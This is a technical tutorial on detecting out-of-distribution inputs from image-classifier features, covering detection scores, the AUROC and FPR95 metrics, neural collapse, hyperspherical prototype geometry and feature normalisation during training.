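# Training classifiers to form compact class clusters on a hypersphere for detecting novel inputs

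## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's features

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Once trained, it assigns one of those classes to any picture, even a picture of something not on the list. CIFAR-10, a small dataset used in much of this research, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on CIFAR-10 will assign a photograph of a fox to one of these classes, probably "cat" or "dog". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on.

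Most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs examine the outputs or internal representation of a classifier that has already been trained. Others change the training itself so that each known class forms a tight cluster in the representation, with wide gaps between clusters. The hope is that unfamiliar inputs will fall in the gaps.

Inputs from the classes and the data source used in training are in-distribution (ID). Several neighbouring fields study almost the same problem, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between them. Novelty detection only involves identifying inputs that fall outside every training class. Open-set recognition also requires correct labels for the inputs that do belong to a training class. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually has both requirements but covers a broader range of tasks and methods. Its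 tests tend to take the unknown inputs from a different dataset, while tests of open-set recognition hold back some classes of a single dataset. These fields have since become less distinct. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that work built on models trained jointly on images and text had come to treat open-set recognition as part of the harder kind of OOD detection. In all three fields the usual target is an unknown class, so a good system should still label a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog.

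### From features to a score

A classifier network has two parts. The first, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, its feature. In ResNet-18, a common small network, the feature has 512 numbers. The second part, the classification layer, multiplies the feature by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class:

$$f(x) = W h(x) + b$$

The result is one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the $C$ logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss, which training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

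$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y(x)$$

An OOD detector computes a score $S(x)$, which is higher for inputs that look familiar, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts an input as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it otherwise. Engineers don't have samples of everything the system might encounter, so they usually set the threshold from ID data alone, for instance so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. It then wrongly flags the other 5%, regardless of what the unknown inputs turn out to be.

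The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

The probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class is badly misleading if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, this probability averaged 91%. But a randomly drawn digit outscored a randomly drawn noise image about 90% of the time, so the probability was still useful for ranking inputs.

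Two later scores skip the softmax and work on the logits. The maximum logit is just that, and the energy score takes a smoothed version of it:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x), \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, commonly 1. The argument for using the maximum logit or the energy score instead of MSP is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a three-class classifier gives a dog image the logits (10, 4, 1) and a fox image the logits (5, −1, −4). The gaps between the logits are the same, so MSP is 99.7% for both images, but the maximum logit is 10 for the dog and 5 for the fox, and the energy score is 10.003 for the dog and 5.003 for the fox. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number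 had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The paper also explains why the MSPs are so close. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference a detector needs.

MSP is also weaker when many classes are similar. A classifier trained on a hundred dog breeds may split its probability among five of them, giving an ordinary dog a low MSP. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that the maximum logit helped little on CIFAR-10 but much more on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Neither logit score has made MSP obsolete, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still ranks it among the strongest methods, even on newer and more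 careful benchmarks.

Instead of using the logits, a detector can measure the distance from a test feature to its nearest training features. It can also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature lies from a class mean and scales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Methods that shape class clusters change how the features are arranged, so they mostly rely on such distances.

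### AUROC and FPR95

Most results are reported as AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It needs no threshold, and random scoring gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that are wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose five images of cats and dogs, the known classes, score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.62, and five images of foxes score 0.95, 0.70, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.30. There are 25 ways to pair a known image with a fox. The known images at 0.99 and 0.97 outscore all five foxes, those at 0.93 and 0.88 outscore four, and the one at 0.62 outscores three. The known image therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%.

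For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the known images. Accepting four of the five would be only 80%, so it must accept all five, which puts it at 0.62. Two of the five foxes, with scores of 0.95 and 0.70, also pass, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

If the lowest-scoring known image scored 0.75 instead of 0.62, AUROC would rise from 84% to 88%, while FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical known images, so a training method can change it considerably without changing the overall ranking much. Real test sets have thousands of images, so no single image has this much effect, but FPR95 is still sensitive to the lowest-scoring known images.

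The literature uses two definitions of FPR95 that are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used standard benchmark, counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of known images falsely flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones. On the first set of toy scores, catching all five foxes means flagging everything up to 0.95. This also flags three of the five known images, so FPR95 is 60% under this definition instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

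### Benchmarks, near and far

A benchmark consists of one training dataset and several others that supply unfamiliar inputs. Near-OOD sets contain new classes that resemble the known ones, and far-OOD sets differ plainly in content or style. The fox is a near-OOD example from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset to CIFAR-10 that has 100 classes and images of the same size. ImageNet, the large-scale training dataset, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Zhang and colleagues pair the datasets as follows.

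| Training classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The two labels are defined differently for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets for CIFAR by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors and labelled the harder ones "near".

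Small choices in building a test set can change what a detection score means. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, kept only 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns for a CIFAR-10 classifier, mostly things like flowers, fruit and household items, because classes such as fox and bear are too close to cat and dog. The test therefore leaves out unknowns that closely resemble known classes. A worse error is to label a class "unknown" when it was in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, to this mistake in a test on scanned documents. The detector had correctly ranked the supposedly novel class as familiar. Retraining without that class raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

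Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for the same symptom, a class that is almost perfectly separable with labels but that every unsupervised detector detects poorly. Only a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images showed it, and Balachandran attributes that to real difficulty rather than leakage. So the standard pairs look sound, but one of the most popular near-OOD tests is unusually hard.

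### The geometry of trained features

What do a classifier's features look like before anyone tries to shape them? Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets and kept going long after the networks classified essentially every training image correctly. In that late phase the features and the classification layer drifted towards one very regular arrangement. They named the drift neural collapse and described it in four parts:

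1. The features of each class shrink towards their mean. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their own class means, $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. They approach a simplex equiangular tight frame.
3. The weights that the classification layer holds for each class line up with that class's mean, apart from a common scale.
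4. The classifier's decision reduces to choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

A simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF) is a set of $C$ vectors of equal length in which every pair has cosine $-1/(C-1)$. In its standard position the vectors are the columns of

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Rotating or rescaling the whole set leaves it a simplex ETF. No equal spacing can be wider, and the argument takes one line. Add up $C$ unit vectors whose pairwise cosine is always $a$. The squared length of the sum is $C + C(C-1)a$, which cannot be negative, so $a \ge -1/(C-1)$. Two classes can point in opposite directions, three can stand 120 degrees apart, and four form a tetrahedron. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 the angle is down to 96.4 degrees, and for a hundred classes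 it is 90.6, barely more than a right angle.

Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that the features of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 collapsed for the training set but not for new images of the same classes. Complete collapse also takes very long training, although *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend towards it appears well before the end. At test time, an ordinary classifier's features therefore form clusters with a fair amount of scatter.

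The methods that shape clusters mostly work with directions and ignore length. Dividing a feature by its length gives $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, a point on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one. On that surface the natural measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which for unit vectors is just their dot product. It carries the same information as straight-line distance, since

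$$\lVert z - \mu \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, z^{\top}\mu$$

when both have length one. A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, and a detector that ranks inputs by one will rank them identically by the other. When $\mu$ is a unit vector that stands for a class, it is a prototype. Compactness is then the typical angle between samples and their own prototype, and dispersion the angle between prototypes of different classes.

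### Why tightening might help, and why it might not

Cross-entropy only weakly encourages compact, well-spread classes. Liu and colleagues' derivation shows that its gradient on the correct logit is proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.4 for an image with a probability of 0.6, and 0.001 for one with 0.999. Once the known classes are comfortably separable, the loss therefore does very little to move an outlying dog image closer to the other dogs, or to move dogs further from cats. The gradient never quite reaches zero, which is why neural collapse does appear if training runs long enough. A loss that acts directly on the angles could make classes compact and well spread sooner, and to a greater degree.

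Tightening classes and spreading their prototypes apart can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Suppose the prototypes for cat and dog are 60 degrees apart, known images stray up to 25 degrees from their prototype, and the fox falls exactly midway. The fox is then 30 degrees from each prototype, only 5 degrees outside either cluster. If the prototypes were 96.4 degrees apart and known images strayed only up to 15 degrees, the midway point would be 48.2 degrees from each prototype and 33.2 degrees outside either cluster. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) use the example of a fox between cat and dog to motivate CIDER, a method that tightens classes and spreads their prototypes at the same time.

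That picture depends on the fox staying midway, but training includes no foxes and the loss does nothing to keep them there. If the network encodes only what separates the ten known classes, it may give foxes much the same features as dogs, and then pushing dogs away from cats moves foxes too. This is Li and colleagues' central objection to detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's features: training does not reward a classifier for learning features that don't help separate its own classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than chance. Three classes make an extreme case, because any feature that separates furry animals from vehicles is enough to identify a cat, but the same problem can occur with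 more classes.

Tightening class clusters could make novel inputs harder to detect. Dogs vary in muzzle, ears and coat, and some of the directions in feature space that capture this variation might also have helped distinguish a fox from a dog. A loss function that pulls every dog towards one point penalises variation in those directions too. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, regard complete neural collapse as the extreme form of this loss of information, but they analyse training sets with a single visual style, such as tissue slides or satellite images, and explicitly exclude CIFAR-10.

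The first experiments gave opposite results on whether tighter class clusters improve detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of one network and found that detection was better where collapse was stronger (a correlation of 0.77), but the features transferred less well to new classes. Ray added a penalty that pulls features towards their class centres, and average AUROC fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different detection scores. Harun and colleagues used energy, which is computed from the logits. Ray used the Mahalanobis distance, which needs a usable estimate of how features vary around each class mean, and the penalty suppresses that variation.

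## Which arrangement of features to aim for

Even when classes are tight and well separated, we still have to choose where on the hypersphere to put them. Most of the theory comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to examples that belong together and different features to examples that don't. Its original form uses no class labels and spreads features in a way that gives a detector little information for identifying novel inputs. Adding labels changes the target arrangement to a simplex ETF.

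### Alignment and uniformity

Without labels, the examples that belong together are two altered copies of one image, such as two random crops of the same dog photograph. The loss compares each such pair with $M$ other images picked at random, the negatives. Let $f(x)$ be the unit-length feature of image $x$, let $(x, y)$ be a pair of copies, and let $\tau$ be the temperature, the number that divides the cosines. Then

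$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^{\top} f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^{\top} f(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i^-)^{\top} f(y)/\tau}}\right]$$

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, identified two properties that this loss favours and wrote a separate loss for each:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\, \lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{-t \lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert^2}$$

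Here $p_{\text{pos}}$ is the distribution of matching pairs, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of images, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants. The alignment loss is small when a network gives two different copies of an image similar features, and zero when the features are always identical. A network that gave every image the same feature would also score zero, so the alignment loss is not useful on its own.

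The uniformity loss takes two unrelated images and computes a quantity that is 1 if their features coincide and shrinks quickly as they separate. With $t = 2$, it is 0.94 at 10 degrees, 0.018 at a right angle and 0.0003 for opposite features. Nearly coincident pairs therefore dominate the average, and a network lowers the loss mainly by separating features that are close together. Wang and Isola proved that only a perfectly even spread over the hypersphere minimises the loss. The average cosine would be a poor substitute, because it is minimised by any arrangement whose features average to zero, including one with half the features at one pole and half at the opposite pole.

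Their main theorem connects the two properties to the contrastive loss. As the number of negatives grows,

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top} f(x)/\tau}\right]$$

Subtracting $\log M$ only cancels the growth of the sum in the denominator. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity, where a network can achieve it, minimises the second. The loss approaches its limit at a rate of $1/\sqrt{M}$, so with many negatives, training on the contrastive loss amounts to optimising both. But no network can fully achieve both on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment puts all copies of an image at a single point, and a finite number of points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

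An even spread keeps as much information as possible about each image, which helps when the features will later be used for another task, but it is a bad target for detection. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (Sohn, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why for the case where all training images come from one class. If the features of those images cover the whole sphere, any unfamiliar input will have a training feature close by, and no region is emptier than another.

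Sohn and colleagues reduced the uniformity by adding rotated copies of the training images and training the model to push each copy away from the other images, which can confine the upright images to a smaller part of the sphere. When each CIFAR-10 class in turn was the known class, average AUROC rose from 89.0% to 92.4%, and on 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 it rose from 82.4% to 86.5%. The rotations also multiply the training data, so reduced uniformity may not account for the whole gain.

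### What labels change

The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) treats all images of a class as belonging together. Graf, Hofer and colleagues proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) that this loss reaches its minimum only when all features of a class coincide and the resulting points form a simplex ETF.

The proof that this arrangement minimises the loss considers all possible batches of images together, because the best arrangement for a single batch depends on which labels are in it, and no arrangement is best for every batch. The proof groups the terms from these batches by how many images share a label. The attraction within classes and the repulsion between them then reduce to sums of dot products, which are smallest when every class has collapsed to a point and the average of all features is zero. The equal spacing follows from the conditions for the bound to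 be exact.

The theorem assumes equally many images per class, at least $C-1$ feature dimensions for $C$ classes, and a network flexible enough to place each training image anywhere. The last assumption is an idealisation, but a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 came close to it. Graf and colleagues measured a loss of 824.731 after 100,000 training steps and 824.523 after 500,000, compared with a theoretical minimum of 824.487. These figures are for training images, and the features of new images scatter more.

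Other losses favor the same arrangement. Graf and colleagues proved a matching result for cross-entropy with features of limited length. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022) went further in *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, which covers cross-entropy with unit-length features and class weights. Again assuming freely placed features and balanced classes, they showed that every local minimum is a simplex ETF, so training has no worse arrangement to get stuck in. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) contains a similar proof for a variant of SupCon, in which altered copies of an image also collapse to one point. In practice, the choice of loss affects how close a network gets to this arrangement. On both CIFAR datasets, Graf and colleagues' networks came closer to equal spacing and formed tighter classes with SupCon than with cross-entropy.

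A simplex ETF is uniform over classes but far from uniform over samples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and at the minimum their features would occupy only ten points. The uniformity loss is lower when features are more uniform. With $t = 2$, it would be about −2.2 for these ten points, compared with −3.9 for features spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions.

Class labels greatly improve features for a detector that identifies unfamiliar inputs by looking for regions without training features. Unsupervised contrastive learning pushes each dog image away from other dog images, filling the sphere with them. With labels, dog images can share one small region and leave the rest empty. This clustering loses variation among dogs, which can matter when the features are reused for new tasks, so *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*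 (2025) treats complete collapse as a problem to avoid.

### The limit on spacing

Equal spacing also maximizes the distance between the closest two classes, even when distances between pairs can differ. The earlier argument for equal cosines also works for unequal ones if $a$ stands for the average pairwise cosine, so that average is at least $-1/(C-1)$. If one pair of prototypes has a cosine below this value, some other pair must have a cosine above it. The closest pair is therefore as far apart as possible only when every pair has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$, which is the simplex ETF.

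The limit is 96.4 degrees for ten classes, 90.6 for a hundred, and 90.06 for a thousand. With many classes, then, the best possible arrangement separates the prototypes by barely more than a right angle.

Some networks cannot place features more than 90 degrees apart. A standard ResNet ends its feature extractor with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine. Graf and colleagues noticed the effect on CIFAR-10, where class means were much closer together than the theoretical spacing. On CIFAR-100, the difference was too small to see. A projection head, a small network placed on top of the features during training, avoids this limit if its output can be negative.

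### More classes than dimensions

A simplex ETF of $C$ classes needs $C - 1$ dimensions. ResNet-18's 512-dimensional features are more than enough for CIFAR-100, but projection heads are often smaller. For example, Ming and colleagues' CIDER uses 128 dimensions, which is enough for up to 129 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what replaces it. They studied cross-entropy with unit-length features and weights as the temperature approaches zero. The best prototypes then maximise the smallest distance between any one of them and the region spanned by all the others. If $d$ is the number of dimensions, the solution depends on how $C$ compares with it:

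- Up to $d + 1$ classes, it is the simplex ETF.
- From $d + 2$ to $2d$ classes, prototypes can sit at the positive and negative ends of the coordinate axes, like the corners of an octahedron. Every pair is then at least 90 degrees apart.
- Beyond $2d$ classes, some pair must be closer than 90 degrees, and there is no general formula. The related problem of maximising the smallest angle between points on a sphere, the Tammes problem, is solved only for certain combinations of $C$ and $d$.

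A 128-dimensional head can therefore keep 256 classes at least 90 degrees apart, but not 1,000. Exceeding this limit does little harm at first. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the feature dimension of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best achievable separation and the test accuracy both fell slowly.

A classifier can be accurate even when its classes are too crowded for detecting novel inputs. Yaras and colleagues placed 100 classes in two dimensions by optimising the features directly, and with normalisation the classifier classified every point correctly. But 100 prototypes spaced evenly around a circle are 3.6 degrees apart, so an unfamiliar input between two of them would be at most 1.8 degrees from a known class.

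Once the spacing is unequal, it also matters which classes are neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two-dimensional features on automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The best prototypes for four classes in two dimensions are spaced at right angles around a circle. In all five runs, cat and dog ended up next to each other. Fixing them on opposite sides lowered test accuracy to 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that kept them adjacent.

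In this two-dimensional arrangement, placing cat and dog opposite each other would not help detect a fox that resembled both equally. The fox would fall halfway between their prototypes, in a direction already occupied by automobile or truck.

### An input halfway between two classes

Suppose the fox does lie exactly midway between cat and dog, and the angle between their prototypes is $\varphi$. Its cosine to each is

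$$\cos\frac{\varphi}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos\varphi}{2}}$$

| Angle between prototypes | Angle from midpoint to each | Cosine to each |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 90° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 96.4° (the limit for ten classes) | 48.2° | 0.67 |

A detector that accepts any input with a cosine above 0.8 to some prototype would accept the fox in the first case and flag it in the other two. To flag the fox, it needs the prototypes to be at least about 74 degrees apart. Most of the benefit comes from widening the separation to a right angle, which lowers the fox's cosine by 0.16. The last 6.4 degrees lower it by only another 0.04. If the known classes were tighter and the threshold could rise to 0.9, a separation of about 52 degrees would be enough.

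Inputs equally close to three or more classes are easier to detect than inputs midway between two. In a simplex ETF of ten classes, an input equally close to three prototypes has a cosine of 0.51 to each. An input between two classes is harder to detect if it leans towards one of them.

### Where unfamiliar inputs fall

Ming and colleagues state the midpoint assumption outright: OOD inputs lie between the ID clusters. Other authors have assumed or observed something different.

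*LoFT* (2025) models unfamiliar inputs as spread evenly over the sphere. The chance that such an input falls within an angle $\theta$ of a given prototype is at most $e^{-d\cos^2\theta/2}$ for $\theta$ below 90 degrees. In 128 dimensions with $\theta = 60°$, this bound is about one in nine million. Under this model, detection would be almost perfect, and spreading the prototypes would not help as long as the accepted regions did not overlap, because each region would contain the same share of unfamiliar inputs wherever it was. The argument for dispersion therefore depends on unfamiliar inputs tending to fall near the known classes.

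They do seem to be. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, estimated how far a feature $z$ must move before the classifier switches from its predicted class $p$ to another class $c$:

$$\tilde{D}(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_p - w_c)^{\top} z + (b_p - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_p - w_c \rVert}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the classification layer. Averaged over the other classes, this distance tended to be smaller for unfamiliar inputs, as it should be if they lie between clusters. Some of the difference could come from length, since a short feature may be near every boundary whatever its direction. But the separation improved when Liu and Qin divided by the feature's distance from the training mean, which removes much of the effect of length. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy, the resulting detector had an average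 FPR95 of 31.09% on four OOD sets. Unfamiliar inputs are closer to the boundaries on the whole, then, but nearly a third still passed as known.

More recent evidence suggests that an unfamiliar input usually resembles one class. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) trained a second network to re-express the features of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer as a few active components out of a large set. Each ImageNet class had its own characteristic components, with very little overlap between classes. Photographs from iNaturalist that the classifier labelled "plant pot" activated the plant-pot components, though more weakly than real plant pots did, and barely activated the rosehip components. The same pattern held on average across all classes. An average over 999 other classes could easily hide a second class that the input also resembles, so these results do not rule out inputs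 midway between two classes. They fit better, however, with a fox that weakly resembles a dog than with one midway between dog and cat. *BootOOD* (2025) found a corresponding pattern on CIFAR-100, where unfamiliar images had lower cosine similarity to their nearest prototype than known images did.

The features of unfamiliar inputs might also lie entirely outside the subspace of the known classes. *NECO* (2023) reports that, late in training, the average feature of an OOD dataset becomes perpendicular to every ID class mean. Detection would be easy if this held for each input, since all the cosines would be zero, but an average can also be perpendicular to a class mean when half the inputs lean towards that class and half lean away. In *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the features of unseen OOD inputs remained almost entirely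 within the subspace of the known classes, even after training with other outliers.

Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they land inside a known cluster. When Li and colleagues trained a network on only airplanes, cats and trucks, for example, dogs landed among the cats. To see how common such overlap is in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate known from unfamiliar features in four ImageNet models, using labelled examples of both. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder datasets. The test could exaggerate the overlap, because a linear boundary may miss inputs scattered through the gaps between a thousand clusters. Where the overlap is real, moving the known clusters further apart does not help detect an input that lands inside one of them.

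### Zou and colleagues' theorem on dispersion

The midpoint example is only an illustration, but *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that links dispersion to the false positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts.

They begin with the threshold. For a score with mean $\mathbb{E}(S)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(S)$ on known inputs, setting the threshold at

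$$\tau_\alpha = \mathbb{E}(S) - \frac{\sigma(S)}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

guarantees that the detector rejects at most a share $\alpha$ of them, whatever the shape of the distribution. The theorem then states that, for a distance-based score at this threshold,

$$\text{FPR} \propto \frac{\hat r_n}{\hat r_o}$$

where $\hat r_n$ is the average distance between samples and their class prototype, and $\hat r_o$ the average distance between prototypes of different classes. Tighter classes and wider spacing should both reduce false acceptances.

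The guarantee makes the threshold very lenient. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, but if the scores had a bell-shaped distribution, 1.6 would be enough to accept 95% of known inputs. The theorem's FPR would therefore usually be higher than the FPR95 that benchmarks report.

A more serious problem is that the stated conditions cover the score and the known classes but not where unfamiliar inputs fall. The proportionality can hold only if unfamiliar inputs stay outside the clusters as the clusters tighten and move apart, which is a more general form of the midpoint assumption. If every dog had exactly the features of a cat, for example, the detector would accept dogs as often as cats, no matter how tight the cat cluster was or how far away the trucks were.

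An average distance is also a poor guide to how far apart the closest pair of classes is, which is where a fox would cause trouble. Zou and colleagues prove that the sum of squared distances over all pairs of $C$ prototypes is at most $C^2$. Any arrangement whose prototypes sum to zero reaches this maximum, not only the simplex ETF, as they state. For example, placing two of four prototypes at each pole gives four pairs at a squared distance of 4, for the maximum total of 16, even though cat and dog might share a pole. Their training loss avoids this by pushing every pair towards the same cosine, $-1/(C-1)$.

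Even taken at face value, the theorem implies little benefit from spacing class prototypes more than 90 degrees apart. If the classes stay equally tight, going from right angles to a simplex ETF lowers the ratio by only about 5% for ten classes and 0.5% for a hundred. Larger reductions have to come from spreading out prototypes that start less than 90 degrees apart, or from making the classes tighter.

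## Normalising features to unit length during training

Ordinary cross-entropy training approaches a simplex ETF only slowly. The smallest change that speeds it up is to divide each feature by its length before the classification layer, a step known as L2 normalisation. The architecture, the labels and the loss stay the same:

```
h = encoder(x)                 # feature, 512 numbers in ResNet-18
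length = norm(h)               # one number per image
z = h / max(length, 1e-12)     # same direction, length 1
logits = W @ (z / tau) + b     # classification layer
loss = cross_entropy(logits, y)
```

The tiny constant prevents division by zero, and `tau` is the temperature. The loss uses `length` only as a divisor, but the length also helps indicate whether an input is novel.

### Setting the temperature

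An ordinary network can raise the probability of the correct class by making the feature longer. Normalisation prevents this, so the logits need another source of scale. Face-recognition networks, which used normalised features before OOD detectors did, often fix the class weights at unit length too and drop the constants `b`. Every logit is then a cosine between −1 and 1, a range so narrow that the softmax is almost flat. With ten classes in a simplex ETF, an image exactly on its prototype has a cosine of 1 to its own class and −1/9 to each of the others, which gives the correct class a probability of only 25%.

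The remedy is to multiply the cosines by a scale $s$, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature $\tau = 1/s$. For an image on its prototype to reach probability $P$, the scale must be at least

$$s \ge \frac{C-1}{C}\,\log\frac{(C-1)\,P}{1-P}$$

The face-recognition method *CosFace* (2018) sets a lower bound on its scale from the same requirement. The bound grows slowly with the number of classes:

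| Classes | Highest probability at $s = 1$ | Scale needed for 99% | Matching temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 11.5 | 0.087 |

When the scale $s$ is too small, the loss differs little between well-placed and badly placed images. With ten classes and $s = 1$, the factor $1 - p_y$ in the gradient is 0.75 for an image in the best possible position and about 0.9 for one with equal cosines to all ten classes.

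If the scale $s$ is too large, the clusters stop tightening too soon. Suppose a dog image has a cosine of 0.5 to the dog prototype and 0.4 to the cat prototype, and ignore the other classes. At $s = 100$ the two logits differ by 10, so the probability of "dog" is already 99.995% and the loss barely moves the image closer to its prototype, although they are still 60 degrees apart. At $s = 10$ the logits differ by only 1, so the probability is 73% and the loss still moves the image substantially closer.

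If the class weights can change length, their length can supply the scale, and the temperature matters less. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) normalised the features but not the weights. Its results were best at a temperature of 0.1 and good anywhere from 0.05 to 1. Accuracy and detection fell substantially above 1 and at 0.01 or below.

### Why the gradient is perpendicular to the feature

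After normalisation, multiplying a feature by a positive number $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, so $L(c\,h) = L(h)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$h^{\top}\nabla_h L = 0$$

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the unnormalised feature. The chain rule gives the same result in more detail:

$$\nabla_h L = \frac{1}{\lVert h \rVert}\left(I - z z^{\top}\right)\nabla_z L$$

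The matrix in brackets removes whatever part of the gradient points along $z$, leaving only the part that turns the feature.

Now take a gradient step of size $\eta$ directly on the feature. The step and the feature form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new feature is the hypotenuse:

$$\lVert h - \eta\,\nabla_h L \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \eta^2\,\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert^2$$

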